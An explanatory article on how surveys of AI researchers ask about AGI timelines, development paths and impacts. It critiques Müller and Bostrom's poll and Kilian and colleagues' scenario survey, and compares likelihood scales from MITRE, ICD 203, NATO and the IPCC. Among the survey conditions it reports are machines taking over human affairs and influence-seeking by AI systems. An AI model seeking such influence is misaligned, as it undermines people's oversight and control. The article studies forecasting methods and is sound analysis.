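# Surveys of researchers about AI development paths: how they ask, what their rating scales mean and how far the answers can be trusted

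## What do surveys of AI development paths ask?

Surveys of AI development paths collect opinions from people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) about how the technology will develop and what will follow from it. A development path is one way AI could develop, described by features such as the technical method, the speed of progress, who builds the systems and how much control people keep over them. Governments, companies and research funders have to plan around these things long before anyone can observe them, so they consult the people who know the technology best. How much those people know about its future is hard to judge without looking at the exact questions they answered.

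On one much-debated path, today's methods keep working until they produce machines as capable as people. This end point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The main method today is deep learning, in which developers train artificial neural networks with many layers end to end on data. The networks learn from examples what earlier programmers tried to write down as rules. Scaling means improving such systems with more computing power, more data and larger models.

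Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a commercially available system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A researcher could expect AI to meet the looser definition in five years and the stricter one in twenty without contradiction.

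### When, whether, and how good or bad

These surveys ask three kinds of questions. Timing questions are about when something will happen. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. Path questions are about which way development will go. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) had experts rate, among other things, how likely AI is to advance by current methods, new ones or a hybrid. Impact questions are about how good or bad the consequences would be. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, and how strongly.

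These kinds of question overlap. A question about when something will happen has to allow for the chance that it never does, and whether it happens at all is a path question. Müller and Bostrom included a "never" option. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year they expect this if it happens at all. Separate questions are cleaner because "never" can't be averaged with dates. In impact questions, respondents usually have to assume that the development has happened. They can therefore rate a path as disastrous while finding it barely credible, and the impact rating alone won't show their doubt.

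### The poll of 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom's poll is a good example, because they published the questionnaire, the invitation letter and the raw data. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the questionnaire to one camp and "human-level intelligence" tends to provoke resistance. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that they could have specified whether "most" means most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

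The abbreviation HLMI has since acquired a second meaning. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have run the largest surveys of AI researchers, use it for the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reproduces this definition. "Every task" is a much stricter standard than "most professions", so dates given under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

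Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses.

| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
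| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

Across all groups, the median respondent gave 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The mean for the 50% chance was 2081, 41 years later than the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean. Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 answers of "never" for the 90% level, so 2075 is the median only among respondents who thought the chance of HLMI would ever reach 90%.

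Respondents then estimated how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. For the impact question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad", which the form described as existential catastrophe.

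The two bad outcomes together make up the 31% that the paper's abstract rounds to one in three. As the table shows, that figure depends heavily on the mix of respondents. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, and they had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors, who mostly do technical work, put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five. Non-response could also have skewed the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They found no sign that the majority who had not replied expected HLMI later than the respondents did, but they also said that three answers were too few to settle the point.

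### Later surveys

Müller and Bostrom trace polls like theirs back to the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about, among other things, the risk that machines would take over human affairs. At first, the surveys that followed their 2012–2013 poll were mostly larger. Grace and colleagues questioned authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. More recent studies also differ in form. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which answers new questions every month and includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments). For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25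 leading researchers instead of using a questionnaire. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Anonymity is meant to weaken the influence of status and conformity, and the rounds let people who misread a definition correct themselves.

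### Possible, plausible and probable

When respondents answer questions about paths, it is often unclear what kind of judgement they are giving, a problem that questions about timing mostly avoid. The vocabulary of path questions comes from scenario planning, the practice of preparing for the future by working through several different accounts of it.

A future is possible if nothing rules it out, so almost any story qualifies. Plausibility is a stronger condition. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) requires enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable". A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that must be consistent with the probabilities the same person gives to related events.

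Suppose a survey offers current methods, new methods and a hybrid as the only routes to AGI, and treats them as mutually exclusive. If AGI arrives, the probabilities of the three routes must add up to 1, so a respondent who gives 0.6 to current methods has 0.4 left for the other two together. The same respondent can consistently call all three plausible. Adding detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, but it may well make it more plausible to a reader, because the details make it easier to picture. For example, if current methods have a 0.3 chance of reaching AGI by some date, and there is a 0.2 chance that a single company would then control the result, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

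Scenario planners disagree about how plausibility relates to probability. Urueña López (2019) notes in *Understanding "plausibility"* that the field requires scenarios to be plausible but has no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it. In the 1970s and 1980s, the oil company Shell kept probabilities out of its scenarios on the grounds that they presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can write for a distant future. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, grounds this practice in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who graded outcomes by how much they would surprise us and paid particular attention to the extremes. Other planners use cross-impact analysis, which requires probabilities because it works out how one event would change the chances of others.

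Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both words and concluded that treating them as an either/or choice had become unproductive. They present a tentative, conceptual proposal for combining the two in various ways. This seems reasonable, but a survey author who wants to combine them still has to know whether each respondent rated plausibility or probability.

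### Planning without a forecast

A list of plausible futures can be useful even without probabilities. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues argue that organisations do better to strengthen their ability to cope with uncertainty than to try to predict. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning. Military planners may disagree about how probable a crisis over Taiwan is, but they prepare for it without waiting to agree, because it is plausible and the consequences would be grave. Sarma and colleagues add that a forecast alone can be of little use to decision-makers, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does not tell them whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

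This argument has a limit, because plausibility is enough to decide which futures to list but helps little in deciding how to divide a budget among them. A planner with ten plausible futures and money to prepare for three must choose, and any weights used to choose will partly serve as probabilities.

That is one reason why readers turn plausibility ratings into forecasts. Another is the wording of the answer options. Researchers who want plausibility ratings often offer choices from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and "likely" ordinarily means probable. These options form an ordinal scale, in which "highly likely" ranks above "likely" but by an unknown amount. Once an analyst codes the options as 1 to 5 and averages them, the result looks like a measurement, and a reader can easily take 4.2 out of 5 for something like an 84% chance.

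Even researchers who ask for probabilities and know the answers' limits can treat survey opinions as evidence about the future. Müller and Bostrom stressed that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make well-founded predictions. In the next paragraph, they took the experts' view that superintelligence is likely within a few decades, and quite possibly bad for humanity, as sufficient reason to research its impact. The recommendation may be sound, and they support it with a second argument that doesn't depend on the survey, but the first argument works only if the experts' opinion is some guide to what will happen.

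### Scoring a forecast

Given time, we can check how well stated probabilities predict events. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten events is well calibrated on them if about eight occur. A single event shows very little, because an 80% forecast allows for failure one time in five.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

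Because errors are squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and reports a probability *q*. The expected score is 0.8(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*², which is lowest, at 0.16, when *q* is 0.8. Reporting 100% raises it to 0.20, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25.

Unlike calibration, the score also measures how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will occur from those that won't. The forecaster who gave 80% to each of ten events, eight of which occurred, was perfectly calibrated but has an average score of 0.16. Someone who gave 100% to those eight and 0% to the other two would have a perfect score of 0.

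Neither check works on a plausibility rating. A respondent who calls a path plausible is not proved wrong if it never comes about, and has not given a number to compare with the outcome.

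## How does a likelihood-and-impact survey of AI scenarios work?

In a likelihood-and-impact survey, researchers divide possible futures into small parts and ask respondents how likely each part is and how good or bad it would be. They then combine the answers into scenarios. Kilian and colleagues did this for advanced AI. The project began as Kilian's master's thesis, according to an early online form called *Scenario Mapping*, and the journal *Futures* published the results in 2023. The recruitment posts, several versions of the form and the average ratings are all public, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

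### The form

Kilian and colleagues described the future of AI with 14 dimensions, such as the timeline, the technical method and the region where the first advanced system appears. Each dimension has three or four possible values, called conditions, which respondents rate. For the timeline, the conditions are under 20 years, 20 to 40 years and over 40 years.

They report 47 conditions in total, but their results table lists 46. Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three (4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46). Their count of possible futures also fits 46. Picking one condition from every dimension gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations, which is the number they report, and a 47th condition would have raised it.

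Respondents rated how likely each condition was, on a five-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". They also rated how each condition would affect stability, safety and security, on a five-point scale from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease". Kilian and colleagues took the likelihood answers from a risk-management scale by the American research organisation MITRE, which assigns each phrase a range of percentages. They devised the impact scale themselves.

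The public likelihood form, headed *Instructions*, contains clear mistakes. It has two different percentage keys on the same page. "Very likely" means 80–95% in the opening instructions but 91–100% just above the questions, so a respondent who was 85% sure would pick "very likely" under the first key and "likely" under the second. The questions on technical method and timeline have "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely" as their lowest two answers, with no "very unlikely" option. The description of the "over 40 years" condition has high-level machine intelligence arriving before 2040, apparently because Kilian copied it from the "under 20 years" condition.

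The form also changed while Kilian was collecting answers. One recruitment post, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk Request for Participation*, describes 13 dimensions and 43 conditions. The glossary for respondents, *Definitions for Conditions*, splits the later timelines at 50 years instead of 40. Kilian and colleagues don't say which versions the published averages come from. If they combined several versions, some averages mix answers to different questions.

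### Who took part

Kilian and colleagues approached university groups working on AI risk, companies with AI safety teams, machine-learning researchers, and analysts of emerging technology, including some in defence and intelligence. They also advertised on forums about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and at conferences on existential risk. They do not report a response rate.

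The researchers received 79 completed likelihood surveys and 42 for impact. They suggest that many experts found the impact questions too speculative, and some respondents told them so. The two short forms were separate and anonymous, according to the recruitment post *AI Alternative Futures*, so a condition's likelihood and impact ratings may come from partly different groups.

Respondents also rated their own knowledge of AI safety and governance as basic, intermediate or expert. Those with basic knowledge gave more scattered and extreme ratings, while the others stayed closer to the average. Kilian and colleagues think this is because experience leads to more moderate judgements. That may be right, but agreement among experienced people doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

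### The main ratings

Kilian and colleagues report each average rating as a number between 0 and 1. Respondents gave the highest likelihood, 0.78, to the United States or Europe developing the first advanced AI. They gave 0.74 both to failures being the dominant kind of risk and to goal alignment remaining the main technical safety problem. A hybrid method, meaning current machine learning plus some further innovation, got 0.72. The lowest ratings went to AI staying about as capable as it was at the time (0.27), the first advanced AI coming from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean (0.27), an individual developer building it first (0.31) and a slow transition over decades (0.33).

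Higher impact ratings mean greater danger. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, got the highest rating, 0.88. An AI arms race got 0.86 and influence-seeking by AI systems 0.84. International cooperation (0.13) and strong corporate safety standards (0.12) got the lowest ratings. Kilian and colleagues call these "lowest impact", but respondents presumably meant that they would do good, not that they would make little difference.

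Respondents worried most about fast takeoff, but they gave it a likelihood of 0.45, below the 0.55 they gave each of the two moderate versions, in which change is more gradual but still rapid. In one, the change catches society unprepared. In the other, which Kilian and colleagues call competitive, governments and companies see it coming and pursue it for advantage.

### Ratings that add up to more than 100%

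These averages can't be read as probabilities, because they add up to more than 1 in all 14 dimensions, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't. The totals range from 1.36 for international governance to 2.16 for race dynamics (how companies and countries compete or cooperate over AI). For the technical method, the average ratings were 0.50 for current methods scaling up, 0.60 for a new method being necessary and 0.72 for a hybrid being necessary, which add up to 1.82. The three timelines add up to 1.51 and the three regions to 1.59.

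The obvious way to make a dimension's ratings add up to 100% is to divide each one by their total. Another way is to subtract an equal share of the excess from each rating. The table shows the results of both methods, rounded to whole percentages.

| Condition | Average rating | Divided by the total | Minus an equal share of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods | 0.50 | 27% | 23% |
| New method | 0.60 | 33% | 33% |
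| Hybrid method | 0.72 | 40% | 45% |
| Under 20 years | 0.42 | 28% | 25% |
| 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 44% | 49% |
| Over 40 years | 0.43 | 28% | 26% |
| US or Western Europe first | 0.78 | 49% | 58% |
| Asia-Pacific first | 0.54 | 34% | 34% |
| Africa, Latin America or Caribbean first | 0.27 | 17% | 7% |

After rescaling, current methods drop from an even chance to about one in four, and the hybrid drops from likely to less than half. The order stays the same, but the size of each probability depends on the correction used. Division gives Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean a 17% chance of building the first advanced AI, while subtraction gives 7%. We can't tell from the averages which figure is closer to what respondents believed, or whether either is close. To choose a correction, we would need to know why the totals are so high.

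Some conditions can come true together, so a respondent can rate more than one as likely. For example, large companies can monopolise AI during an arms race between governments. It is unclear whether the options in the question about technical method can also overlap. The heading is about which paradigm "could lead to high-level capabilities", and several could, so a respondent who went by it could consistently rate all three as likely. But the description beneath it refers to a new or hybrid method being "needed", which rules out current methods being enough.

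Overlap between the answers doesn't explain the excess for the regions, since only one region can be first unless there is a tie. Whether it explains the excess for the timelines depends on how respondents read the badly worded description of the "20 to 40 years" condition, which has it arriving "before sometime between 2040 and 2070". Someone who took this to mean "by 2070" would include the years before 2040. On that reading, the 0.66 for arrival by 2070 and the 0.43 for later arrival add up to 1.09, and most of the excess disappears. But the answer label was simply "20–40 years", and Kilian and colleagues treat the condition as a separate period.

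Respondents had only five answers to choose from, so they had to round their probabilities. Kilian and colleagues don't explain how they turned the words into decimals. If they used the midpoint of each percentage band, rounding could push a respondent's total well above 100%. For example, a respondent might give three conditions probabilities of 41%, 41% and 18%. Under the key just above the questions, the answers would be "even chance" twice and "unlikely" once, with midpoints of 50.5%, 50.5% and 25.5%. These add up to 126.5%, the highest total that rounding can produce under that key when the respondent's own probabilities add up to 100%. Under the other key, the highest total is 130%.

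Rounding can also lower the total. Someone who gave each condition a one-in-three chance would answer "unlikely" three times, for a total of 76.5%. A cruder coding, in which the five answers count as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, could produce a total of 1.6, which would be enough to explain the totals for timelines and regions but not the 1.82 for technical method.

**Parts and wholes.** People also tend to give the parts of something more probability than the whole. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description gets some amount of support from the evidence and examples that come to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of their combined support:

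P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A vague description brings fewer examples to mind than a detailed one, so people judge it less likely. In one experiment, people gave death from "natural causes" a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they gave separately to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

In the AI survey, a respondent rating current methods has to compare them with "anything else", a vague description that covers both a new method and a hybrid. Suppose each of the three methods has a support of 1 when described by name, but "anything else" gets only 1.2 instead of the 2 that the other two methods would get separately. Each method then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.2) = 0.45, and the three probabilities add up to 1.36.

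This effect probably has a limit too. It seems reasonable to assume that "anything else" gets at least as much support as the strongest alternative it includes. The ratings of the two best-supported methods can then add up to at most 1, and the weakest can get at most 0.5, so the total can't exceed 1.5. The total for timelines is just over that limit, the total for regions is above it and the total for technical methods is far above it. Support theory may well explain part of the excess, but on this assumption it can't explain all of it.

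Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition independently, so nothing reminded them to make their answers add up to 1. The researchers also described the task as a ranking exercise in which respondents should pick the best, middle or worst option. A respondent who ranks three conditions this way might answer "very likely", "even chance" and "very unlikely". These answers average about 0.5, so they total about 1.5 whatever the respondent believes about the probabilities. Four answers spread evenly over the scale would total about 2.

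The published averages closely resemble this. The average total is 1.66 for the ten dimensions with three conditions and 2.02 for the four dimensions with four conditions. The totals therefore seem to depend more on the number of options on the form than on anything about AI. Respondents who stayed near "even chance" would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the averages. Either way, the instructions and the answer format seem to be the best general explanation, with real overlap between conditions also contributing in some dimensions.

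On this view, we can learn something about respondents' opinions from the order of the ratings within a dimension, but much less from their size. Even the order is unreliable when ratings are close. If individual answers typically fell about 0.25 from the average, the standard error with 79 respondents would be about 0.03. The gap between 0.50 for current methods and 0.72 for a hybrid would then be much larger than chance is likely to produce, but gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 elsewhere in the table could easily be due to chance.

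Survey authors who want probabilities can have respondents divide 100% among the options, as Müller and Bostrom did for the outcomes of HLMI. More recently, experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated a probability distribution over five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic. Both methods work only if the options are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so survey authors have to find overlaps before sending out the form.

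### General morphological analysis

Kilian and colleagues used the ratings in a version of general morphological analysis. In this method, analysts list a problem's main features, give each a set of possible values, and treat every combination of one value per feature as a possible state of the whole. They then remove the combinations whose values contradict each other. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered the method for problems too complex to put into numbers, according to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2002).

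Nobody can inspect 15 million combinations, so analysts inspect pairs of values. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) uses the example of a study of Swedish policy on bomb shelters. One value was to build shelters only in the largest cities, and another was to give everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter. These contradict each other, so every combination that contains both is impossible. Analysts also remove pairs that conflict with what we know about the world and, with more caution, pairs that break a norm, such as an ethical rule.

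Removing one pair of incompatible conditions can rule out many combinations. In the AI survey, "low capability" means that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, and "fast takeoff" means that it surpasses human level within days. The two can't both be true. Each belongs to a dimension with four conditions, so one combination in 16 contains both, and removing the pair would eliminate 944,784 combinations. Removing such pairs reduces millions of combinations to a manageable number. Ritchey (2022), in a later overview also called *General Morphological Analysis*, puts the usual reduction at 90% or even 99%.

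Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they had removed redundant and inconsistent ones. Ritchey's 2015 article gives a formula for the number of pairs at the start, which counts only pairs from different dimensions. With 46 conditions in total, and with *v* for the number of conditions in each dimension, it comes to

½(46² − Σ*v*²) = ½(2,116 − 154) = 981.

So more pairs remained than the 46 conditions can form. Kilian and colleagues probably included three further conditions from the end of the form, about unusual kinds of superintelligence, such as the internet becoming intelligent as a whole. Adding these as a 15th dimension gives ½(2,401 − 163) = 1,119 pairs, one fewer than the reported number. Labels such as "ASI 2" and "ASI 3" in their network analysis, which match none of the 46 conditions, also suggest that the three were included.

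If this is right, they removed almost no pairs except those from within the same dimension, such as a fast takeoff with a slow one. Their example of an inconsistent pair, a condition paired with itself, fits that reading. They would then have skipped most of the main step in Ritchey's method, where people discuss each pair and decide whether its two conditions can coexist. The survey couldn't replace that discussion because it had no questions about pairs.

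Kilian and colleagues calculated how the ratings of different conditions correlated, and they treat strong correlations as signs that one development could influence another. But a correlation shows only that people who rated one condition highly also tended to rate the other highly, which could happen just because some people give higher ratings in general. The correlations between whole dimensions are even harder to interpret, because they use the average of the conditions within each dimension. If the three likelihoods in a dimension added up to 1, as probabilities of exclusive conditions must, their average would be one third for every respondent, and averages that don't vary can't be correlated.

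### Why an average can't describe a combination

Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging its two likelihoods and its two impacts. In their example, AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff has 0.55, and they use the average, 0.53, as the likelihood of the combination.

This can't be a probability, because the combination can't be more probable than AGI alone, at 0.51. The exact joint probability depends on how the two are related:

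- If a competitive takeoff happens in every future with AGI, it is 0.51, the highest possible value.
- If the two are independent, it is 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28.
- If they coincide as rarely as the two numbers allow, it is 0.51 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.06.

The average of two conditions' probabilities is higher than the probability that both occur, unless the conditions are equally probable and always occur together. This is because the joint probability can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, which is itself below the average unless the two are equal.

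Averaging also hides differences between pairs of conditions. Low capability (0.27) and a first system from the United States or Europe (0.78) average 0.525, as do AGI (0.51) and a first system from Asia-Pacific (0.54). If the conditions in each pair were independent, the probability of both being true would be 0.21 for the first pair and 0.28 for the second.

The error grows as a scenario gets longer. The most dangerous of the paper's four scenarios includes these seven conditions: a fast takeoff (0.45), in a single organisation (0.38), within 20 years (0.42), in Asia (0.54), during an arms race (0.67), by current methods (0.50), after a sudden gain in usable computing power (0.56). Their average is 0.50, which looks like an even chance but doesn't help estimate the probability that all seven hold. That probability can't exceed 0.38, and it would be 0.007, or less than 1%, if the conditions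 were independent. They surely aren't, since an arms race could well speed up a takeoff, so the true figure could be much higher than 1%.

To work out a joint probability, we need a conditional one, such as the chance of a competitive takeoff given that AGI arrives. If respondents had put that at 0.8, the joint probability would be 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.41. In a bracketed note in the *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk* post, Kilian suggests conditional probabilities as an alternative to averaging. Nobody would answer 981 such questions, so a survey would have to select a few pairs that matter.

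### From pairs to four scenarios

The last step was to group pairs of conditions with similar scores using k-means clustering, a standard algorithm. The algorithm treats each pair as a point positioned by its scores. The user chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with that many centres. It then assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

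Kilian and colleagues chose to use four groups, so the number isn't a finding about the future. The algorithm groups pairs with similar scores, even if they don't fit together in one story. For example, two pairs can both score 0.5 for likelihood and 0.6 for impact while describing incompatible futures. Kilian and colleagues then assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a narrative for each group.

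| Scenario | Main features | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, AI capability stays low and misuse is the main risk | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Large companies and blocs of countries compete, and society struggles to keep up | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General abilities emerge from many interacting AI systems | About 2042 to 2062 |
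| Emergence | An arms race in Asia leads to a fast takeoff under central control | Before 2042 |

As Kilian explained in *AI Alternative Futures*, participants rated separate elements rather than whole scenarios, and Kilian and colleagues combined the elements into scenarios afterwards. They score Emergence as somewhat unlikely and write that participants ranked Shadow Intelligent Networks "between somewhat and very likely". But many respondents may have found a hybrid method likely and a network of AI systems likely without finding the whole scenario likely.

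### "Not about prediction"

Respondents complained about the survey while it was still running. Some pointed out that the conditions depended on one another and weren't mutually exclusive, and Kilian and colleagues responded by telling people to judge each one independently. Others struggled with the impact questions. In a note to the recruitment post, Kilian admitted that these were hard to judge, advised people to choose the best or worst option available, and promised that "the output will make sense". In a later comment, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and a first attempt that offered a lot to learn from. According to another comment, morphological analysis doesn't usually involve surveying people, and the questions had "been a challenge".

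One researcher who read a request for participants raised a more basic objection: people would need to work through many different scenarios before they could give good answers, and otherwise the survey would collect vague intuitions. The effect of a fast takeoff, for example, depends heavily on whether anyone expects it. Kilian was also sceptical about forecasting such things, but replied that the survey aimed only to sort elements into broad categories. Kilian added that any future version would leave out the likelihood questions, which made up half of the survey, because they get people thinking about probability.

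Kilian's main defence, stated in almost every version of the form, was that the project was "not about prediction or forecast, nor statistics". This is a good answer for part of the work, because a government can test its plans against Emergence without knowing how probable it is. For that use, it doesn't matter that the ratings add up to more than 1.

The defence doesn't cover the places where Kilian and colleagues treat the ratings as probabilities. They put the 20-to-40-year timeline "at 66 percent", and a caption describes the same result as "almost 70 percent probability". They report goal alignment and failures as "74 percent likely". They also compare their results with earlier surveys and forecasts, and conclude that researchers have come to expect powerful AI sooner and have lost confidence in a fast takeoff. The comparison can't show whether researchers changed their minds, because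 some of the difference could come from the questions. Müller and Bostrom, for example, asked for dates, while Kilian and colleagues had people rate periods one at a time.

Kilian's case for surveying researchers also rested partly on their ability to predict how AI will develop. The *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk* post argues that an AI researcher's view on whether deep learning could lead to AGI is "much more trustworthy than a random guess". That may be true, but the survey provides no evidence for it.

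## What does the MITRE likelihood scale mean, and do people read such scales as intended?

The likelihood scale in the AI survey began as a tool for managing government purchases of complex equipment. MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit* divides probability into five bands: 0–10% is "very unlikely to occur", 11–40% "unlikely", 41–60% "may occur about half of the time", 61–90% "likely" and 91–100% "very likely". The scale comes from Pamela Engert and Zachary Lansdowne's 1999 user's guide to MITRE's risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by likelihood and impact.

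A project team might use the scale for the risk that a supplier delivers late or that a new radar fails its tests. The team estimates a probability for each risk, rates the harm it would do, and ranks the risks from most to least critical. MITRE's *Risk Impact Assessment and Prioritization* says a major purpose of the ranking is to help decide where resources should go.

MITRE asks for a single percentage per risk. The percentages need not be exact to rank the risks, as long as the group estimates them all consistently. If a team overestimates every probability by a similar amount, the likelier risks still rank above the less likely ones. Everyone should agree on each number before moving on, and if they can't, the programme manager decides. MITRE also advises teams to write down their reasons, because they may have to revisit a rating when conditions change.

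### From a project team to an anonymous survey

Kilian and colleagues used MITRE's bands but reversed the procedure. A project team using MITRE's scale picks a number and the phrase only describes it, whereas respondents to the AI survey picked a phrase that the researchers then converted to a number. The wording of the phrases therefore mattered much more in the survey than it does for a project team.

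The worksheet version of *AI Alternative Futures* also changed the phrases. Its answers ran from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely", with "somewhat likely" and "somewhat unlikely" on either side of an even chance. It listed MITRE's percentages separately, without phrases, and the column heading referred to each condition's "plausibility". If we match the two lists in order, "somewhat likely" means 61–90%. Few people would call an 88% chance "somewhat likely", so a respondent who ignored the percentages might well have chosen "highly likely".

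Only one of the two conflicting keys on the later public form was MITRE's. The other defined "very likely" as 80–95%, the same range that US intelligence agencies use, so Kilian may have mixed up two scales.

The survey was also anonymous and had a single round, so respondents couldn't discuss their ratings as a project team can. In discussion, team members can discover that they disagree only because they have different events in mind, and then agree on which event to rate. The average of the survey answers won't show this kind of misunderstanding.

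MITRE also points out that a project team is estimating a conditional probability, the chance of an event given a condition that already holds. An example is the chance of a late delivery given that the supplier has just lost half its staff. Better likelihood phrases won't help much if the event is vague. In the AI survey, respondents who rated the chance of an arms race had to decide for themselves whether to assume that AGI was close. Saeri and colleagues were more specific, asking experts to estimate the probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments continue as they are and add no further AI-specific safeguards.

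### The same phrase on different scales

Even on MITRE's own page, "very likely" has two meanings. The page also includes a scale that Paul Garvey published in 2001, in a case study of a large information-system upgrade. It has eleven bands, and "very likely" means 75–85%, with "almost sure" and "extremely sure" above it. An 80% risk is therefore "likely" on the first scale and "very likely" on Garvey's. On another scale, for operational risks, "likely" has no percentage and means several times in a career or in the service life of a piece of equipment.

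Other organisations have their own likelihood scales. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets the terms they use in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). NATO has a similar scale for its intelligence reports, and the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has one for its scientific assessments.

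| Phrase | MITRE | Garvey | ICD 203 | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or similar | – | 0–5% and 5–15% | 1–5% | – | Under 1% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 0–10% | – | 5–20% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Unlikely (or not likely) | 11–40% | 15–25% | 20–45% | 10–40% | Under 33% |
| About even | 41–60% | 45–55% | 45–55% | 40–60% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 61–90% | 65–75% | 55–80% | 60–90% | Over 66% |
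| Very (or highly) likely | 91–100% | 75–85% | 80–95% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Almost certain, or similar | – | 85–95% and 95–100% | 95–99% | – | Over 99% |

The table leaves out a few of Garvey's middle bands, including "not very likely" (25–35%), which confusingly means a higher probability than "not likely" (15–25%). NATO's bands are almost the same as MITRE's. The IPCC's bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees only the word "likely" could reasonably take it to mean 66–90%, since the IPCC would presumably have written "very likely" for anything higher.

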